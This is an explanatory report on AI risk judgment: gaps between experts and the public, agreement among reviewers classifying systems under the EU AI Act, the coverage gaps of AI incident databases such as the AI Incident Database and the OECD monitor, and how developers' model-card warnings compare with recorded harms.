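American surveys also show that the gap between experts and the public depends on the risk. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that 56% of the public but only 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs. For the loss of human connection, the figures were 57% and 37%. Equal shares of both groups (55%) were concerned about bias, and slightly more experts (70%) than members of the public (66%) were concerned about people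 getting inaccurate information from AI.

Pew collected these answers in 2024, so neither group was judging the AI systems of late 2026. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, notes that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still relied on the survey, which covered 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, to describe the gap in optimism.

Experts can also be more pessimistic than the public, depending on which experts are surveyed and what they are asked. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, 70% of technology experts expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be more negative than positive, compared with 37% of the public. Experts were also more pessimistic than the public about privacy (79% against 66%), but less pessimistic about jobs (43% against 55%). The share was 46% in both groups for people's relationships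 with others, where Pew had found a 20-point gap.

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and received nearly 4,000 answers. Respondents named their own worries instead of choosing from a list. Karanam, who did most of the hand-sorting, reports that malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and a separate category for keeping AI under control and in line with human values accounted for 4.0%.

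Karanam presents this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and it does show that such fears don't dominate the field. But a researcher whose greatest worry is election fraud may also think extinction is a serious risk, so the 3.4% figure doesn't measure how many researchers take it seriously. Karanam also says the answers are valuable for reasons other than prediction.

The researchers' answers were too vague to be much help to a company deciding which of its products to check first. Nearly a quarter mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use, but few of these described a particular case. Only 0.7% of answers fell into the category for risks in specific fields such as health or law.

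### Does a gap mean that the public is wrong?

Inferring from these surveys that the public is too frightened requires three doubtful assumptions: that both groups answered the same question, that the question was factual, and that the experts were closer to the truth.

Brauner and colleagues asked experts and the public about risk "for yourself personally". They also asked about risk to society but left those answers out of the analysis because they were so similar to the answers about personal risk. A computer science professor and a call-centre worker may face very different risks from the same technology, so they can disagree and both be right. When the scenario was that AI "threatens my professional future", the public rated the risk at 15 and the experts at −13. Language could also have contributed to the differences, since the public took the survey in German and the experts in English.

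Much of the disagreement about job losses is over values rather than facts. The experts thought it somewhat more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (57 against 46), and the two groups rated the risk about equally. But the experts' overall judgment of that outcome was close to neutral, at 3, while the public's was −34. Experts may be thinking of the work AI would save, while laypeople may be thinking of the people who would lose their wages. Unemployment figures could not show that either group had put the wrong value on a lost job.

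Experts also have a stake in AI. In the Pew survey, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but only 39% of those at companies did. The difference could come from self-interest, or company staff may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. People who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them. The stake doesn't affect every answer, since Karanam found that researchers in industry and academia were about equally likely to name existential risk.

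The demographic problem that Rowe and Wright described also applies here. About 78% of the experts in Brauner and colleagues' sample were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and the experts' median age was about 36, compared with 51 for the public. In Pew's expert group, 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI. Some of the gap between experts and the public may therefore be due to age and gender rather than expertise.

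The experts are probably closer to the truth on some points. For instance, someone who builds AI systems should know better than a randomly chosen adult whether a model can explain its decisions. But an expert who knows how a system works doesn't necessarily know how employers or criminals will use it. Brauner and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than laypeople's.

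None of these surveys compared either group's answers with actual outcomes. The likelihood ratings have a ten-year deadline, but a researcher would have to decide how many jobs count as "many" before scoring "destroys many jobs", and a six-point rating isn't a probability. Probabilities that an event will happen by a set date are easier to check, and some surveys have collected these from the public for a major AI harm event.

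When the public objects to an AI use, practitioners can at least find out what kind of disagreement it is. Suppose a hospital wants software to choose treatments, and its patient panel objects. If the patients expect the software to make more mistakes than doctors do, trial results can help settle the disagreement. If their concern is that they would have nobody to question about a decision, a low error rate doesn't address it, and the practitioner's technical knowledge is no reason to overrule them.

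## Whether practitioners agree with one another

A few studies have tested whether people classify the same AI systems the same way, or have tested something similar. Most asked participants to place the systems in the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. The samples are tiny, and some participants were academics rather than practitioners.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 proposals. Each calls 20 of them high-risk, but only 10 proposals are on both lists.

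| | Second reviewer: high-risk | Second reviewer: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: high-risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer: not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The reviewers gave the same answer on 80 proposals, so their observed agreement is 0.80. If each had picked 20 proposals at random, both would have picked a given proposal 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would have left it out 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the expected agreement is 0.68. As a formula, Cohen's kappa is

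kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here it is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. The reviewers got a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are generous, because when one of these two reviewers flags a proposal, there is only a 50% chance that the other does too. Of the 30 proposals that at least one of them flagged, 20 would get a closer look from one reviewer but not the other.

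### How disagreement limits accuracy

When two reviewers disagree about a case, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed

observed agreement + (1 − observed agreement) / 2 = (1 + observed agreement) / 2,

which is 90% for this pair. The formula also works for a larger panel, using the average agreement across all pairs.

Reviewers can reach the 90% ceiling and still miss many harmful uses. If only the 10 proposals on both lists turn out to be harmful, each reviewer is right about 90 proposals, having caught every harmful one and raised 10 false alarms. If all 30 flagged proposals turn out to be harmful, each reviewer is still right about 90 but has missed a third of the harmful ones. A company can't tell from agreement alone which case it is in.

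### Sixteen people and eight systems

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Tough Decisions?*, gave 16 people short descriptions of eight AI systems and asked them to place each system in one of the four risk levels of the draft AI Act. Seven participants had a legal background and nine had a technical one. Four of the systems, such as a spam filter, were "obvious" because the draft dealt with them directly. Earlier writers had described the other four as complicated. These included a social robot for children with autism and a tool that predicts reoffending.

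Each participant sorted four systems unaided, then the other four using a 20-question decision tree. They spent about a minute and a half on each system, and one participant with a legal background sorted the first four in 57 seconds. Many of the unaided answers were therefore probably close to snap judgments.

Hanif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but also works for more than two judges and for judges who each see only some of the cases. In each cell below, the first figure is without the tree and the second is with it.

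| | Legal background | Technical background | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, obvious systems | 71.4% → 78.6% | 61.1% → 66.7% | 65.6% → 71.9% |
| Agreement, obvious systems | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.32 → 0.44 |
| Agreement, non-obvious systems | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.16 → −0.03 | 0.23 → 0.09 |

Unaided participants did much better than the 25% expected from picking levels at random, but they still got about a third of the obvious systems wrong. The tree's benefit is doubtful. Overall, correct answers rose only from 21 to 23 out of 32, and because everyone used the tree second, practice alone could explain the gain.

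Agreement on the non-obvious systems was poor without the decision tree and close to chance with it. Only eight people judged each system in each round, so a few changed answers could account for the drop. But the tree could plausibly have caused it by making people answer a series of narrower questions, where a single different answer can send them to different risk levels. Without those questions, two people who share a vague sense that a robot for autistic children is risky will give the same answer, even if their reasons differ. Hanif and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the participants with legal training, who agreed with one another less when they used the tree, even on obvious systems.

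Some of this disagreement may not involve any error. Hanif and colleagues' answer key lists two possible levels for the robot, and two for a speech transcription tool. The accuracy ceiling assumes that each case has one right answer, so it doesn't apply to these systems.

### Where the doubts come from

Much of the trouble comes from the wording of the law. While the EU's AI Act was still being negotiated, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems for ordinary company functions, such as purchasing and customer service. Its study, *AI Act* (2023), lists 19 of them as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%), one as possibly prohibited, and 42 as unclear (40%). Depending on how the unclear cases were resolved, the high-risk share could have ranged from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

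These are one organisation's verdicts, so they don't show how often reviewers disagree. But when a careful reader of the law can't place a system, two reviewers who have to choose a risk level could easily disagree. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. One likely reason is that the law requires some companies to look for money laundering and fraud, and appliedAI could not tell when such a company is acting "on behalf of" the authorities. If it is, its software could count as a high-risk law enforcement tool.

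The 78 industrial practitioners in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues had similar problems with the final 2024 text. Each classified an AI system using a web tool that turned the Act into a series of questions. Researchers watched 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone. The observed group struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", the second of which can decide whether a system is high-risk. Someone who knew "safety component" from machinery law could apply the wrong definition without noticing. "Direct interaction" with people and "synthetically generated content" also caused doubt.

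Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A practitioner may need to know the details of some 20 laws to answer it. Although participants rated access to an expert as very helpful, only six of the 67 clicked the button for an expert's contact details.

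Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure agreement or accuracy, but they observed a mistake that several practitioners made. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, these practitioners considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended use, which often led them to the wrong legal level. Judging whether a system is dangerous requires thinking about misuse, so the classification error may have come from good judgment about risk.

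The bottom two levels, limited and minimal risk, are also hard to tell apart. According to *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI classifiers on written scenarios, the Act does not clearly separate them, and the classification can depend on which keywords a description uses. Confusing these two levels is less serious than misjudging whether a system is high-risk, because limited-risk systems mainly have to meet disclosure duties.

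### Rating harm that has already happened

Reviewers of proposals have to imagine what could go wrong. This should be harder than rating past events, but people disagree about those too. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of the same 10 incidents from a public database. They followed the same written instructions and used no outside information. For each incident, they chose a risk level under the AI Act and rated the severity of 10 types of harm.

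The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa. It was 0.56 on the Act's risk level, which is "moderate" by the usual convention, but only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair". This kappa penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, so if two reviewers pick the lowest and highest of four levels, the penalty is nine times that for adjacent levels.

With only 10 incidents, the difference between the two figures could easily be noise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that reclassifying one incident would move the rate of exact matches on the Act's levels by 10 percentage points, and that weighted kappa is even more sensitive. Gaps in the incident reports may also have caused some of the disagreement. But severity is half of the Act's definition of risk, and if two people can't agree on how severe an accident was after reading the same account of it, they are unlikely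 to agree more often about hypothetical accidents.

The researchers also gave the incidents to eight language models. On the Act's risk levels, four models agreed with the reviewers' final joint answers less often than chance would predict. After the researchers added clarifications to the instructions, one model, Opus 4.6, reached the level of agreement between the two humans. They had developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. Still, the improvement suggests that vague definitions cause some of the disagreement, at least among models.

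### Two rating studies from late 2026

Experts can agree on the risk level of one AI system and disagree on that of another. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five academic experts in AI ethics for the risk level of two open-source tools. All five said that a tool for ranking job applicants' CVs was high-risk. The other tool marks out structures in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell, so at most three of the five were right.

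Two tools are too few to estimate how often experts disagree, and the researchers chose the medical one because its risk level depends on a disputable fact. The experts had also seen output from software that treated both tools as high-risk, which may have influenced some of them to do the same. They all agreed about the hiring tool, which fits appliedAI's finding that nearly all human resources systems were clear cases.

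The study also shows how a chance-corrected score can mislead. The five experts marked 37 software-written requirements for correctness on a five-point scale. Any two of them agreed on whether a requirement earned at least a 4 for 91% of the requirements, yet alpha was −0.13. Alpha was low because about 95% of the marks were 4 or 5, and two people who gave high marks that often, but at random, would also agree about 91% of the time. Some experts were also consistently more generous than others, which pushed alpha below zero.

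A company can run into the same problem if its reviewers pass almost everything. Two reviewers who each flag two proposals in 100, and never the same ones, agree on 96% of proposals but have a kappa just below zero. The 96% hides their completely different ideas of what is dangerous, but with only four flags between them, kappa is too unstable to prove the difference. The company would learn more by giving its reviewers harder cases.

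Trained raters can reach much higher agreement. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, had four raters sort 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by whether each mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, a company procedure or documentation. Their kappa was 0.69, calculated with a version of the statistic for more than two raters. The raters had first practised on 21 of the requirements, and the instructions were revised until agreement reached at least 0.61.

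The raters were sorting sentences of law, which is very different from sorting uses of AI. Still, they agreed least (0.61) on the question that required the most judgment about what can go wrong, which was whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk. For one pair of raters, agreement on this question was only 0.46. All four raters had similar professional backgrounds and worked at the same institution, which Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues consider a plausible reason for their consistency.

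### A legal category is not a measure of danger

A practitioner can be wrong about a system's legal risk level and still be right about its danger, or the reverse. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that lawmakers set the Act's risk levels by weighing possible harm against a system's purpose and the burden of regulating it. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, for example, but makes an exception for medical or security purposes. Software used for those purposes may intrude on employees just as much, but it is classed as high-risk instead of prohibited.

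A system's risk level can also stay the same when the danger changes. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk level simply by having a person check the system's output, because the intended purpose has not changed. But a competent checker could prevent much of the harm. Two reviewers may therefore agree that the system is high-risk with or without a checker, but disagree about which version is safe enough to use.

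Money may also affect the answers. Providers have some room to decide that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, which exempts it from the high-risk requirements. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this could lead to "risk hacking", where companies choose methods that put their systems at a lower level. appliedAI instead expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk level to be safe. In either case, practitioners who face the same incentive may agree for reasons that have little to do with the system they are assessing.

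### The rules reviewers now have to apply

Lawmakers have since redefined one of the terms that gave practitioners trouble. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the old definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for providers to apply. Under the new definition, in force since 27 July 2026, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant only to improve performance does not meet the first test, but it can still meet the second. Freshfields cites an example from the draft guidelines of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently but could cause a carbon monoxide leak or an explosion if it fails.

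The studies of practitioners by Hanif, appliedAI and Schnitzer's team predate the new definition, so practitioners may now find the newly defined term easier. They also have more time to learn it, since the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027. But much of the supporting material is unfinished. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

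The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Shared examples should help reviewers give the same answers, but the Commission notes in the draft's opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. Until it rules on disputed cases, researchers who test practitioners on less obvious cases will have no authoritative answers to compare theirs with.

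## What incident records count and what they leave out

Reviewers who disagree about a proposed use could try to settle the matter by checking public databases of AI incidents to see how similar uses turned out. These databases depend heavily on press coverage, and their gaps can make reviewers' intuitions look more or less reliable than they are.

### How a bus crash became incident 1825

On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. It was the first day of the service. The bus was carrying six passengers, an operator and a safety officer, and the crash injured none of them. The city suspended the service and posted a notice that gave the cause as unknown.

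By 14 November the notice was in the AI Incident Database. Contributors submit documents, mostly news articles, and a human editor decides whether each describes an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, and checks whether the event is already in the database. Atherton and McGregor explain that an incident number stands for an event and that reports are evidence of it. Later articles about the bus therefore add reports but not incidents. The crash became incident 1825, and the database now lists five reports for it.

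*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. A bus hitting a wall in a tourist town passes these steps easily. Software that gives some home-care patients shorter visits than others could fail at the first step, because each patient sees only their own schedule.

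### Three databases and their sizes

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, works much like the AI Incident Database. The third, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, is automated. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards and everything else.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
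| Source | Public submissions, mostly news, checked by editors | Published reports, mostly news and trade press, checked by editors | Automatic news feed, sorted by language models |
| Scope | Alleged harms and near harms | Incidents and controversies, including those over algorithms and automation | Harms, plus hazards that could plausibly lead to harm |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 (mid-November 2026) | Hundreds of incidents (2025) | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (early December 2026) |

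*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives the AIAAIC figure. The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and it has grown quickly since.

The OECD monitor has more than ten times as many entries, but not every entry is a separate harm. In spring 2026, 37% of its entries were hazards. One entry, OECD's *Japan Expands Autonomous Bus Trials to Address Driver Shortage* (2023), covers bus trials at Fukuoka Airport and states that nobody had reported any harm. The monitor also processes news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a month later can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for 2025 cases in the United States linking chatbots to self-harm and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles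 about the problem, three individual cases remained.

### How the gaps affect a verdict on intuition

News coverage favours surprising and controversial stories. Richards and colleagues, who studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, add that contributors submit only a small fraction of the incidents that reach the press, and almost all of those come from English-language media.

Checking practitioners' intuitions against incident records probably makes the intuitions look more reliable than they are, because both draw on the news. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals, including some academics, and found that they kept up with AI harms through news alerts, personal contacts and ad hoc searches. If the same headlines make a reviewer afraid of deepfake scams and also fill a database with them, the match is weak evidence that the reviewer was right.

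Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that election coverage there had prompted a deliberate search for older local stories, and warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. The same batch included the reported failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023. For three years, a reviewer who had worried about such a system would have seemed wrong to anyone checking this database.

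Each incident gets one number, regardless of severity. In Incident 1503, a name-reading system skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Incident 1492 is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. McGregor (2020) points out in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes share a single number. A plain count is therefore unfair to reviewers who flag only uses that could kill people. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but the two reviewers in the MIT pilot reached only fair agreement on how severe incidents were.

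Slow harms often have no event to report. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call the database's definition of an incident "eventy" and describe a backlog of submissions that did not meet it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model. A reviewer who had flagged the model would seem to have raised a false alarm, and one who had approved it would seem right. If most reviewers overlook slow harms, this gap makes reviewers as a group look more reliable than they are.

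Companies know about many failures that outsiders never hear of. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database explains that a candid internal account of a harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports instead. Aviation avoids this problem with a voluntary reporting system. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, NASA runs the system, doesn't regulate airlines, and can guarantee anonymity.

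The effect of this secrecy depends on which harms stay hidden. In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged 100 of 1,000 uses and caught 12 of the 20 harmful ones. If half of the harms stayed secret, whether or not the reviewer had flagged them, the measured hit rate would still be 60%, but the share of flags that seemed correct would fall from 12% to 6%, making the reviewer look too cautious. The measured hit rate would rise if harms from approved uses were more likely to stay secret than harms from flagged ones. That could easily happen with internal software, which feels harmless and is never seen by customers.

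### When a warning works

In April 2026, senior US officials called the heads of major banks to an emergency meeting about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the officials feared could enable advanced cyberattacks. They urged the banks to strengthen their defences, according to the OECD monitor. If the banks did so and every attack failed, there would be no successful attack to record, just as there would be none if no attacker had tried. A sceptic could call the warning exaggerated in either case.

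When a company acts on a reviewer's warning and prevents the harm, incident records leave out that correct prediction. The more of these warnings the company acts on, the less accurate the reviewer appears. Suppose the company in the earlier example repaired nine of the 12 harmful uses that its reviewer had flagged. The records would show only three hits and eight misses, so the hit rate would appear to be 27% instead of 60%. If the company repaired all 12, every recorded harm would come from a use the reviewer had approved, and the reviewer would seem worse than useless even though the warnings had prevented more than half of the harm.

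Recording hazards preserves some of the missing evidence. On 1 December 2026 the OECD monitor logged AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries as a hazard, because security teams had stopped them before they did damage. But it also logged Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction as a hazard, so the number of hazards doesn't show how many harms people prevented. A company could learn more by recording what it changed each time someone flagged a use, then looking for similar uses elsewhere that went ahead without the change.

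### Dividing by the number of uses

Even a complete list of harms would not show which uses are most dangerous, because people use some systems far more than others. Suppose a database has these two entries:

| | Recorded incidents | Times used | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 50 | 100,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Use B | 5 | 100,000 | 50 |

Use A has ten times as many recorded incidents as use B, but B is 100 times as dangerous per use. A reviewer who had flagged B and approved A would look wrong if judged by the count, even though the rate supports that decision. Both figures can matter. If the incidents are equally serious, A has still done more harm in total, and a regulator might reasonably start with A.

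The rate leaves out the same unreported incidents as the count. If B's incidents are crashes that always make the news, and A's are private harms, fewer than one in 100 of which are reported, A could be more dangerous than B even per use.

Judging the AI Act's risk levels also requires knowing how much AI use falls into each one, which nobody knows. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 3% of incidents in the AI Incident Database would fall into the Act's prohibited level and 35% into its high-risk level. If only 10% of all AI use were in those two levels, a use there would be about 5.5 times as likely to lead to a recorded incident as a use elsewhere, even though 62% of recorded incidents fall outside them.

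### A framework that can answer "unclassifiable"

The framework that Mengesha and colleagues propose tries to separate a rise in danger from a rise in use. The analyst begins with a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and compares their growth:

change in harm per exposure = ln(harm₂ / harm₁) − ln(exposure₂ / exposure₁)

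A negative result means that each use has become safer. The combination of the two trends gives one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Each estimate also gets a grade for its evidence. Direct measurement from an authoritative source is best, followed by a combination of partial sources, then expert judgment. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate and the answer is "unclassifiable". Overall confidence can be no higher than confidence in the estimate with the weaker evidence.

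Driverless cars in the United States show why it matters to divide incident counts by usage. Regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused property damage but no injuries. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is roughly scaled up from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, assuming it accounts for between 49% and 68% of the total. The crash rate is lower than in 2024 at either end of that range. The framework assigned a 91% probability to "mitigating".

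A second case concerned how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek help. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations with these failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million between 2024 and 2025, while conversations in which users sought this kind of help rose from 4 million to 12 million. By these figures, the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the framework gave a 59% probability to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

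That conclusion is less well supported than the one about cars. The researchers calculated the number of failures by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed failure rate, so the improvement comes entirely from that assumption. They took the rate from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations and applied it to every company's chatbots.

The other three of the five worked cases came out as unclassifiable: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Five chosen examples can't show how often the framework would fail in general, but the reasons it failed here are likely to recur. Attackers don't report their failed attempts, so nobody can count exposure to cyberattacks or scams. Among financial firms, recorded breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the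 sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may only reflect a change in who supplied the data. A practitioner who is sure that AI-enabled attacks on banks are getting more dangerous may be right, but public data can't confirm it.

### What incident data can settle

A single well-documented incident refutes the claim that a kind of harm can't happen. In incident 1585, for example, Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, which counts against the view that an automated content filter could never do much damage. Many entries record allegations, so reviewers should read the underlying reports before relying on an entry.

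Incident data can't show how common a harm is. Verified cases give only a minimum, and the self-harm example suggests that the true number can be much higher. A large number of incidents also can't prove that reviewers were wrong to approve a use unless someone knows how often people use it and what share of the harm gets reported.

An empty record is weak evidence against the risk of a rare catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would almost certainly make the news. Suppose each use of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. After 100,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that none has occurred, in which case a reviewer who had called the system safe would seem to have been right.

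## Risks that experts list and harms that are recorded

Incident records let us compare the kinds of harm that AI developers warn about with the kinds that reach the news. If developers write mostly about biased language while criminals use AI mostly for fraud, the developers may be worrying about the wrong things. The records are a poor test of whether a reviewer was right about a single use.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They compare developers' written warnings with researchers' lists of risks and the harms in the AI Incident Database, and conclude that developers and researchers share "blind spots" for malicious use and misinformation. The gaps they found are large, but such gaps can arise even when no one has overlooked a risk.

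### From 461,181 model cards to 37,401 warnings

Hugging Face is a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models. In July 2024 it held 765,973 models, and 461,181 of them had a model card, a page on which the developer describes what the model does and, ideally, what could go wrong.

Rao and colleagues searched the cards for sections on topics such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse, and found them in 64,116 cards (14%). In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the site's template text in place, and others only pointed to another card. That left 9,668 cards with real warnings, about 2% of the total.

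The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to break the warnings into short statements, such as "Generates factually incorrect information", and sort them into seven categories. This produced 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them duplicates. Removing the duplicates left the 2,863 distinct risks in the catalog. GPT-4o chose the same category as a human reader for 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

The researchers' risks came from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), usually called the MIT Risk Repository, which then contained 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The recorded harms came from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, which GPT-4o sorted into the same categories as the risks.

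| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | 18% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 23% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18% | 4% |

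Bias and technical failure made up a much larger share of developers' mentions than of incidents. They still account for just over half of incidents, so the developers' main worries were reasonable. Developers most underrepresented malicious use, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15% of incidents but only 2% of developers' mentions.

The researchers' smaller shortfall in malicious use comes entirely from fraud, which makes up 5% of their entries. Other malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, account for 12% of their entries and 8% of incidents. The researchers match the incidents almost exactly on technical failures overall, but differ greatly on the kinds of failure. The repository has 73 entries about AI pursuing its own goals, compared with three incidents, and 70 about AI that lacks capability or robustness, compared with 202 incidents.

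### What a missing warning means

A risk's share of mentions depends on how many other risks people list, so it doesn't measure how likely the risk is or how many people thought of it. Suppose 100 developers each list 25 risks of a voice-cloning model, and every list includes scams. Scams would make up only 4% of the mentions. If each developer then deleted 15 minor technical warnings, the share would rise to 10% without anyone becoming more worried about scams.

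The real lists were much shorter, with about four warnings per card. The 1,493 mentions of malicious use came from at most 1,493 of the 9,668 cards with real warnings. Roughly 85% or more of those cards therefore left malicious use out, unless GPT-4o classified the warning under another category. There are several possible reasons for the omission.

Developers often copy risk warnings from other model cards. Of the risk sections in the cards, 96% were exact duplicates. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that people who adapt an existing model often extend the original model's card. If 1,000 people adapt a model and keep its warning about bias, the comparison counts that warning 1,000 times. On average, each distinct risk in the catalog appears 13 times among the mentions, so the developers' column may largely reflect what the developers of a few popular models chose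 to write.

Rao and colleagues defend counting duplicate risks by arguing that the same risks or harms may also recur in the other two sources. But they counted 869 incidents, not the 4,406 news reports about them. Counting each distinct risk once would have been closer to how they treated incidents.

A developer may also leave out malicious use because the model has few malicious uses, as with one that identifies flowers. Or the developer may have considered misuse but seen no reason to discuss it on a public page that mainly explains how to run the model. Developers of popular models seem to write more. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular model cards and found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The sample is very small, and a section on limitations may not cover malicious use.

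### Lists of risks as forecasts

The researchers' column has a different problem. The frameworks in the repository were written to cover the kinds of risk that exist, not to forecast which would happen most often, so fraud would get an entry however many cases the researchers expected.

Part of the researchers' shortfall may also come from a difference in sorting. Rao and colleagues used the categories that human coders had assigned to the repository's entries, but had GPT-4o sort the incidents. When they tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 entries under malicious use that the human coders had put elsewhere. If GPT-4o had sorted both sources, the researchers' share could have been as high as 20%, close to the 22% for incidents. An error of that size couldn't explain the developers' 4%.

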